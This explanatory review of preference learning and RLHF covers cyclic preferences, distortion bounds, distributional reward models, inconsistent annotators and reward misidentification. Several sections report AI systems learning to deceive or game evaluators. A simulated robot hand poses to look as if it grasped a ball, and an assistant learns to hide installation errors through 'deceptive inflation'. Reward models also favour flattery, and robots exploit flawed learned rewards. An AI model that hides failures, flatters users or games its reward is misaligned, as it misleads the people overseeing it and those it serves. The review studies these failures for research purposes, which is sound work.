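There is little evidence yet that handling circular preferences makes assistants better. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger language model judge the results. The judge preferred their best Nash-trained model to an RLHF model 60% of the time, but models trained with other settings of the same algorithm were preferred only 28% to 56% of the time. They say the experiment was meant to show that the method is practical, and that a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of the underlying reward and preference models.

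*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a preference model that needs less computation. Comparing 100 responses in pairs takes 4,950 runs of an ordinary preference model. The new model processes each response once and represents it as an arrow, usually in several dimensions. In two dimensions, the preference between two responses depends on the lengths of their arrows and the sine of the angle between them. Three responses whose arrows point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock can therefore each be preferred to the next one around the clock face.

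On four datasets that Zhang and colleagues built to contain circular preferences, this model predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. They also trained chatbots with both models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares replies with those of a reference model, the chatbots trained with the new model won more often in all 12 settings. But these chatbots wrote longer replies, and after a correction for length they did worse in 10 of the 12.

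### How much average utility can be lost

Even when the pooled preferences contain no cycles, pooling comparisons can produce a policy that serves people badly on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss with a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that the method can deliver as little as half of the achievable average utility.

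They assume that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own. A number k, the same for everyone, multiplies the utilities and sets how reliably people choose what is better for them. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that limit and, when k is large, at least about k, twice the distortion of Nash learning.

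| k | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably. Reliable choosers pick the better reply whether it is slightly or vastly better, so their choices give less information about how strongly they prefer it.

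An example with k = 5 shows why no method can do better. Suppose 9.2% of people value reply A at 1 and all other replies at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and all other replies at 0.04. The first group chooses A almost every time, and the second chooses it 45% of the time. Together they split evenly on every comparison, including those that don't involve A. Reply A has an average utility of 0.092 and the others have 0.036, but nothing in the data identifies A.

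RLHF can do far worse when training must also keep the policy close to its starting point. Suppose that k = 10 and there are three replies:

| Reply | Value to 999 people in 1,000 | Value to 1 person in 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |

Suppose also that C appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on their rare wins against C. A wins about 6 in 10,000 comparisons with C, and B wins about 10 because of the one person who loves it. The reward model therefore ranks B above A. This does no harm if the policy can give C, which has the highest score. But suppose the starting policy gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C. A limit of 0.69 nats on the KL divergence then lets training move the policy to any mix of A and B, but not to C. RLHF therefore trains the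 policy to give B, which has a hundredth of A's average utility.

Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with k in examples like this. Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares A with B directly, and 73% of people choose A.

These are worst cases, and this one arises only when the comparison data is very unlike the starting policy's own output. In the standard recipe, the compared responses come from the starting policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. The mismatch is more likely when developers reuse comparisons collected for another model.

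### Different answers for different groups

A policy that does well on average can still fail a minority, and one that gives everybody the same replies cannot tell only low-income students about aid. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. A user can belong to several groups at once, such as parents and people who work from home, but can receive only one reply. The paper's algorithm keeps a separate mixture of replies for each group and blends the mixtures for all the user's groups.

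With enough data, the algorithm gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite reply, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would under the best single policy for that group.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person for training, then used other people's ratings to measure how well each method served six groups. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under their algorithm, 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Training on the whole population with Nash learning raised average satisfaction but left the worst-served group worse off than random serving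 did.

Developers have to name the groups in advance, and the system must know each user's groups when it replies. For the college assistant, this would mean asking students about family income or guessing it from their messages, and some students would reasonably object to either. The guarantee also improves only if group membership helps predict users' preferences.

### Scores with a spread

If nobody recorded the hidden context, a reward model can at least indicate where it matters. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that people prefer response A to response B depends on (μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²). Another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. A wide spread suggests that people would judge the response very differently depending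 on something the model doesn't receive.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves rather than hidden context. In the version with means and standard deviations, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and only 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected the mixture without information about which instruction applied to which comparison.

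They then took jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and paired a safe reply to each with a harmful one. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often its scores matched people's judgements of which of two replies to a harmless prompt was more helpful. The distributional model here is the version with a fixed list of scores.

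| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a response's score distribution. A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt is often helpful in the narrow sense, so it may have a high mean, but it also has a wide spread because the two instructions conflict. For example, a harmful reply with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 has a cautious score of about −4.2. A safe reply with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a cautious score of about −1.2, so it ranks higher.

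All of the improvement came from this caution, since the mean score did worse than a standard reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured only how the reward models scored prepared replies. They did not train a chatbot on the scores and try to jailbreak it.

Cautious scoring would make the college assistant worse. The values in the earlier table give the aid information a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and the other content a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With normal distributions, their cautious scores are about −7.3 and −0.1, so the assistant would avoid the subject of aid even though it has the higher mean. A wide spread can mean that the information harms some people or greatly benefits a few, and developers have to find out which before they penalise it.

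Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify a more basic problem, which is that comparisons alone cannot determine how large the standard deviations are. If every mean and every standard deviation doubles, all the predicted choices stay the same.

Their solution adds two rough labels to individual responses, one for clearing a low bar and one for clearing a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If a response clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If it clears the low bar only 69% of the time and the high bar still 50%, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2.

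Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which several judges had voted on each comparison. When trained on one of these, MultiPref, their models scored between 78% and 82% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 72% for a Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark, however, one version scored 58.2%, below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. With HelpSteer3, another of the four datasets, results improved over Bradley–Terry on both benchmarks.

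The extra labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model or an AI judge. They recorded only whether each response's single quality score passed a threshold, so they contained no direct information about how people disagree. The Bradley–Terry models were trained without these labels, so some of the gain may come from the information about quality that the labels added. Labels from several people for each response would better test whether the spreads measure human disagreement.

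### Learning a new person's preferences from examples

Developers can also train several reward models, one for each kind of user or each objective. With separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, they could choose openly how to combine the scores. Training them requires a record of which comparison belongs to which model. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) add that a fixed set of models works poorly for people unlike those in the training data, and that adding a new model means collecting more comparisons and training again.

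Researchers have proposed a single model that adapts to a new kind of person from a few examples. It takes as input some comparisons that such people have already made and predicts their next choice without any change to its weights. Sun and colleagues proved that a simple one-layer model given only choices will still make wrong predictions for some people, even with unlimited examples, because once a preference is strong, choices reveal little about how strong it is.

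Response times can supply the missing information. In a standard psychological model of decisions, evidence for one option builds up until it reaches a threshold, and it builds faster when the options differ more in value. If the gap in reward rises from 4 to 8, the chance of choosing the better option barely changes, from 98.2% to 99.97%, but the average decision takes about half as long. In this model, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly proportional to the gap in reward.

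Sun and colleagues first tested this on simulated people whose preferences differed from any in the training data. A small language model, GPT-2, predicted 69% of their choices correctly without response times and 88% with them. They then used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 examples from participants left out of training, accuracy rose from 63% to 71%.

Choosing a snack is much simpler than judging two chatbot replies. A labeller may spend a minute reading two long answers and then find the choice easy, so the total time is a poor measure of how strong the preference is. The theory also relies on average times from several people with the same preferences, so someone must first identify those people. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably and suggest looking for other signals of how strongly people feel.

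## Inconsistent and mistaken human judgements

Response times, cautious scores and group labels help developers interpret people's choices, but all three rely on those choices reflecting what people value. Labellers misread replies, miss faults, and answer questions they have no opinion on. The harm depends mainly on whether these mistakes tend in the same direction.

Most work on reward learning assumes that people pick the better option more often than the worse one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes Boltzmann rationality as the most popular model of noisy choice. A Boltzmann-rational person picks an option worth v with a probability proportional to exp(kv), where k sets how reliably they choose. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the values multiplied by k. Such a person makes mistakes but still picks the better option more than half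 the time.

### Why more judgements do not remove a bias

Suppose reply A is plain and accurate and worth 2 points to users, while reply B is confident but contains an error and is worth 1. With k = 1, labellers choose A 73% of the time. If they flip a coin instead of reading in one judgement out of ten, A's share falls to 71%. The fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.89, but A still ranks first. The measured share also varies by chance, by about 4.5 percentage points with 100 judgements but only 0.45 with 10,000.

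Now suppose the labellers read every word, but a confident tone makes a reply seem 1.5 points better than it is. B then seems worth 2.5.

| Labellers | Choose A | Fitted reward of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 73% | 1.00 |
| One judgement in ten at random | 71% | 0.89 |
| Swayed by a confident tone | 38% | −0.50 |

If the same bias towards confident replies affects every comparison, the fitted reward includes a bonus of 1.5 points for sounding confident, and nothing in the choices distinguishes this bonus from something people value. Collecting more judgements only measures the wrong reward gap between replies more precisely. A policy trained on this reward with a weak KL penalty would then give the confident but mistaken reply almost every time.

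### How often people contradict themselves

Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people answer survey questions without having an opinion. Philip Converse asked the same people the same political questions at different times and found that their answers were only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the judgements used in RLHF have the same problem, especially when they concern values.

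Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for people who had rated similar items differently. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies during conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Both use scales of roughly 100 points. A small language model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

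These percentages are a poor guide to how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, and a different reply may deserve a different score. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a far larger pool of PRISM pairs gave a rate of 54.9%. The PluriHarms figure came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the person had correctly rated the more harmful prompt higher.

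The three remaining PluriHarms pairs are more informative, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. About 17% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points.

| Request | Mean harm rating, first wording | Mean harm rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
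| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Individuals' ratings were about equally inconsistent for the last two requests. For the app, the changes between wordings nearly cancelled out, so the averages differ by only about one point. For the reactor, the first wording scored 15 points higher on average, and one person rated the two versions 100 and 0. A reward model trained on many such ratings would learn little from the noise in the app ratings but could learn to treat one way of asking about reactors as safer. The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though, because the first mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms, which some people may reasonably find more worrying.

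*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, tested how consistently people judge replies. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Participants could also call the replies about the same, and a switch to that answer counted as a change, so these rates are further above chance than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

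This much inconsistency is compatible with the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who has an 80% chance of choosing reply A each time will agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The model also predicts that strong preferences will be steadier than weak ones. Most preference datasets record each person's verdict on a pair only once, so if 80% of judgements favour A, researchers cannot tell whether everyone wavers or a fifth of people firmly prefer B. Personalised replies would help only in the second case.

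### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues sort judgements into four kinds, which they think developers should treat differently. They applied the scheme to 44 PRISM cases in which one person's scores for the same reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points.

- Non-attitudes (25 cases) are answers from people who have no preference but have to give a rating. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard such ratings or give them less weight.
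- Constructed preferences (14 cases) are opinions that people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Better questions might help here, for example by asking about accuracy and tone separately.
- Measurement artefacts (4 cases) come from confusion or inattention. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's question received 47 and 1 from the same person. The remedy is clearer instructions or better screening of labellers.
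- Genuine preferences are real attitudes, and developers should train on them even if they are not fully settled. The single case was a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, which one participant scored at 63 and 85.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged a case to be a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine a reason to care about its content, so, unsurprisingly, every inconsistent rating of a greeting ended up in that group. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable opinion can produce identical scores. Since they sorted only inconsistent ratings, the counts don't show how common each kind is in the whole dataset.

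Non-attitudes are probably the least dangerous of the four for a reward model. If people score greetings at random, two greetings will receive similar average scores, and the reward model will learn that neither is better. This wastes money but does little other harm. Constructed preferences can do more harm when everyone sees the same wording or layout, because it may bring the same consideration to everyone's mind. For instance, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

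Asking labellers the same questions again would not expose every problem. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each could answer consistently while judging a different quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers have no easy way to screen annotators in advance.

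This result uses "inconsistent" in a different sense, for people whose ratings varied widely within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random selections of their own ratings. Someone who gives every privacy prompt 20 and every self-harm prompt 90 counts as very consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within each topic may not. The more consistent annotators are therefore not necessarily right. In a simulation with panels of five annotators, drawing all five from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing them from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

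Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering annotators in this way improves a trained model. But they estimate that checking for inconsistency by repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation project.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every comparison has a hidden true answer. Their algorithm estimates these answers from the annotators' votes, estimates each annotator's reliability from how well their votes match the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. With one setting of the method and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote 0.51.

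Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks. Their approach is better suited to careless errors than to shared biases, because careless errors tend to make an annotator disagree with the others. If four out of five annotators wrongly prefer an answer because it sounds confident, the algorithm will tend to treat their choice as correct and the fifth annotator as unreliable.

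### The same behaviour fits opposite values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that developers cannot learn people's biases, and then correct for them, from behaviour alone, however large the dataset. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

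Suppose Dana buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Most people would guess that Dana wants money and overestimates the chance of winning. Three stranger explanations fit everything Dana does equally well:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Dana is perfectly rational | 1 for whatever Dana does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Dana is perfectly anti-rational | −1 for whatever Dana does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
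| Dana has no preferences | 0 for everything | Produces Dana's behaviour whatever the reward |

An assistant that believed the first explanation would buy Dana more tickets. One that believed the second would try to stop Dana from doing anything Dana normally does, and one that believed the third would have no reason to help at all. Watching Dana for longer would not show which explanation is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what Dana would do in every situation.

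When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Running a planner on its reward function yields the person's behaviour, so a program that describes the planner and reward function can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three strange explanations need only a few lines more than that shortest program, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

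The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, since it has to specify how much Dana overestimates the odds and whether the same error affects scratch cards and horse races. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it, but they do prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If Dana's true reward function is R, a planner with the reverse tendencies and the reward −R produces identical behaviour, and reversing both signs adds very little to the program. These results hold for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

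The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry, because its predicted choices stay the same if k and all the scores change sign. Engineers avoid the problem by assuming that k is positive, which means that people tend to choose what they think is better. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about values or rationality that observation cannot supply.

That assumption is very safe, since hardly anyone tries to pick the worse reply. The Boltzmann model's assumption that all mistakes are random is riskier. In the example with the confident reply, the labellers' choices could mean that they enjoy confidence or that it misleads them, and the model always yields the first explanation. A developer could point out the error in reply B and ask the labellers to choose again. Treating their second choice as the better guide to their values is also a normative assumption,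 though few people would object to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may be solvable. People routinely judge whether others are acting against their own interests, and they often agree with each other, so they must share some assumptions. A few of these assumptions, combined with enough data, might be enough to solve it.

### How accurate a model of people needs to be

No model of human choice is perfect, so it matters how easily small errors in the model cause large errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for systems that learn by watching people act.

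Hong and colleagues first show that when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a model of human behaviour can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong reward. Their proof changes the person's behaviour only at the precise actions in the dataset. For example, the person might be unusually likely to steer at exactly 12.31 degrees but not at 12.30 or 12.32. A spike that narrow hardly affects the model's overall accuracy, but the learning algorithm relies entirely on the observed actions. They consider this unlikely in practice, because real people's behaviour doesn't spike exactly where the data happen to fall.

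Their second result rules out such spikes by requiring that the logarithm of each action's probability curve downwards as the reward's parameters change. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Then

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

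where c measures how strongly the curve bends. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the squared error averages at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves this limit. In experiments with simple grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward, including when they used demonstrations from real people.

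The limit is reassuring only when the model is close to the truth. In the earlier example, labellers chose A 38% of the time, while the unbiased model predicts 73%, a divergence of 0.27 nats. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates their condition. They measured errors in the reward itself because even a small error can have large effects in some environments.

Biases can even make preferences easier to infer if the model includes them. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver stuck behind slower traffic. A driver who plans well ahead may do the same thing whether or not they like speed, so we can't infer that preference from their behaviour. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't.

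To test this more widely, Chan and colleagues simulated people with biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The simulated people acted in small random environments, and an algorithm that was given their bias inferred which of 64 reward functions they had. For every type of bias except prospect bias, the inference was more accurate at some strength of the bias than for a perfectly rational person. People with prospect bias feel losses more keenly than gains and grow less sensitive as the amounts increase.

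The benefit disappeared when the algorithm treated a biased person as merely noisy. In some cases it did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming random noise. Each simulated person had a single bias chosen by the researchers, whereas real people have a mixture, including some that psychologists have not yet discovered.

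### Judging from a partial view

A labeller with sound values and no bias can still reward bad behaviour if they can't see what happened. In an early OpenAI experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the ball, and the evaluators approved.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses the case where the evaluator lacks information that the AI system has, which is the reverse of hidden context. In its model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and then chooses according to the average value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the choice as a judgement of what really happened, so it trains the policy to produce results that look good.

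In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −4 to the user and an untouched system is worth 0. When the user sees no error message, they think there is a 75% chance that the assistant changed nothing and a 25% chance that it hid a failure. A hidden failure therefore seems to be worth −1, and a visible one −4. The user prefers the hidden failure about 95% of the time, although the two are equally bad, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

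Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, and their definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The opposite risk is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to make a good impression, for example by filling a log with needless detail to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues proved that if a given outcome always looks the same to the evaluator, any policy that RLHF wrongly ranks highest must show at least one of these faults.

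Evaluators also usually judge a reply before anyone has acted on it, so their approval depends on the benefit they expect. Suppose users ask a chatbot about a persistent cough. A reassuring reply is worth 1 point to those who are well and −40 to those with a serious illness who then delay treatment. Advice to see a doctor is worth 0 to everyone. If labellers think that 1% of these users are seriously ill, reassurance seems to be worth 0.59 on average, and 64% of them choose it. If the true figure is 5%, reassurance is worth −1.05. The labellers care about the right things and are wrong only about how common serious illness is, but every choice they make passes that error on to the reward model. Flattery can win approval in the same way, and Ghafouri and colleagues worry that health assistants could similarly learn to say what comforts patients instead of what helps them.

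*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what evaluators believe. If the evaluators thought the robot had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping, so training should reward real grasps rather than poses that only look like grasps on video.

Their method describes behaviour as a list of features and assumes that an evaluator adds up the values of the features they believe are present. Suppose valid code adds 4 points and a security flaw subtracts 6. An evaluator gives 4 to a valid program whose flaw they miss and −2 to another whose flaw they notice. An algorithm given only the information that both programs are flawed would average the two scores and estimate that a flaw subtracts 3. If it is also given which flaw the evaluator missed, it can calculate the correct penalty of 6 from the second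 program alone.

This works only if evaluators sometimes notice the problem. If they never detect a security flaw, their feedback does not show how much they mind one, and a reward function that favours flaws fits the feedback as well as one that penalises them. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model's internal representations as the list of features. They would estimate what people believe by prompting that model to think like a typical evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe the proposal as preliminary and have not tested it.

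The method also has the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. An evaluator who approved of the robot's pose could have valued grasping and misjudged the video, or could have seen the gap and not minded it. Asking evaluators what they think happened is much easier than asking them to describe all their values, but developers still have to decide which mistakes to correct.

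## How a reward model learns the wrong lesson from correct labels

The errors described so far come from people who contradict themselves, are swayed by a confident tone or can't see what happened. A reward model can also go wrong when every label is correct, because many reward functions fit the same comparisons.

### A word counter that is right 90% of the time

Suppose labellers compare pairs of answers to history questions and always choose the better one. In 90% of pairs, the better answer is also the longer one, since someone who knows a subject well usually has more to say about it. One reward model scores quality, and another just counts words. The table shows how often each model scores the better answer higher.

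| Pairs of answers | Model that scores quality | Model that counts words |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs like the training data | 100% | 90% |
| Pairs in which length and quality are unrelated | 100% | 50% |
| Pairs in which padding makes the worse answer longer | 100% | 0% |

If the dataset has only ten pairs, there is a 35% chance that the longer answer wins in all of them, and both models fit every pair. With 1,000 pairs, the word counter gets about 100 wrong. But more data of the same kind can't rule out every wrong reward function. If no answer in the dataset cites an invented source, a function that scores quality and adds five points for each invented source also fits every comparison.

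*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this ambiguity mathematically. Several reward functions can fit even unlimited data, but this does no harm if they all lead to the same behaviour in the intended use. Adding 100 to every score, for instance, does not change behaviour. Confusing quality with word count does, because rewarding word count leads to ever longer answers rather than good ones.

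A real network also has to estimate quality from the text, which is much harder than measuring length. Suppose its estimate picks out the better answer in 80% of pairs, whether or not that answer is longer. Length, at 90%, is then the more reliable clue. The reward with the lowest loss gives the longer answer ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 points, and the answer that seems better ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. When the two clues conflict, the longer answer scores 0.81 points higher. This is the right choice in this dataset, because the longer answer is better in 69% of such conflicts. The reward model uses its clues as well as possible, and its reliance on length becomes a problem only when answers get longer without getting better.

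### Where the wrong features come from

In this example, length and quality are correlated because both depend on how much the writer knows. Padding adds length without adding knowledge. Causal confusion means treating a feature as the reason for a preference when it only occurs alongside the reason.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this error in simulated robots. For each task, they used a known reward function to generate about 52,000 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them, and trained a robot on that model. For comparison, they trained another robot on the known reward function itself.

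| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the robot that did badly scored higher on the learned reward than the robot trained on the true reward. The reinforcement learning had therefore worked, and the fault was in the learned reward.

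In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's face from the front, so moving it toward the back of the head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to give higher rewards when the spoon was further back, so the robot earned extra reward by moving it behind the patient's head.

In the reaching task, the reward model failed on behaviour unlike its training data. It correctly gave a lower score to an arm that folded up than to one that reached the target. But its score also rose with the speed of one joint, which had nothing to do with the true reward. The trained robot folded its arm and spun very fast, and the reward model scored this higher than reaching the target. A neural network gives a score to any input, however strange, and the training comparisons do little to constrain its scores for inputs far from the examples they cover. When Tien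 and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds, the robot did much better.

Reward models for text are harder to clean up, because they start as language models that already represent a huge number of features. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from different starting models on the same sets of comparisons. For some skills, the starting model mattered far more than the comparisons. In mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat models ten times larger built on Llama 3.1. Preferences about style may also carry over from the starting model, though this experiment did not measure them.

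### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can find out which features a reward model overrates by changing one feature and keeping the rest of the response as similar as possible. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature, so both versions in each pair were rewrites. Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

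On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half, which is worse than chance. The presence of the exaggerated feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

Reward models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, so a strong preference is not always an error. Reward models and people can also favour a feature at similar overall rates yet disagree about individual pairs. The reward models favoured flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people in 40.6% of those pairs. AI judges, which compare two answers directly, chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people.

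All four reward models had been trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these. When only one response in a pair used a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, which would justify a reward bonus of just 0.18 points if jargon were the only difference. People liked jargon even less in the rewritten pairs, possibly because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, while the rewriting added only the jargon.

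### Why training finds the errors

A reward model error that affects few of the starting policy's responses can affect most of the trained policy's responses. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, so an undeserved bonus of b points for a feature multiplies the odds of producing that feature by exp(b/β).

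Suppose 1% of responses flatter the user, and the reward model scores flattery half a point too high. With β = 1, training raises the share of flattering responses to only 1.6%. With β = 0.1, it raises the share to 60%. If the reward model scored flattery half a point too low, the share would fall to 0.007% at the same β. Training makes the features that a reward model overrates more common and those it underrates rarer, so the remaining errors are mostly overestimates. The policy can also combine overrated features. An answer that is long, flattering and full of jargon may resemble nothing in the comparisons, which would make its score unreliable.

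Some errors attract the policy much more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In the paper's simplest setting, the push towards a response equals its current probability multiplied by the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. Training doesn't push the policy towards a response that scores below the average, so an error in its score usually doesn't matter. Errors on very rare responses also matter little at first, though this guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues.

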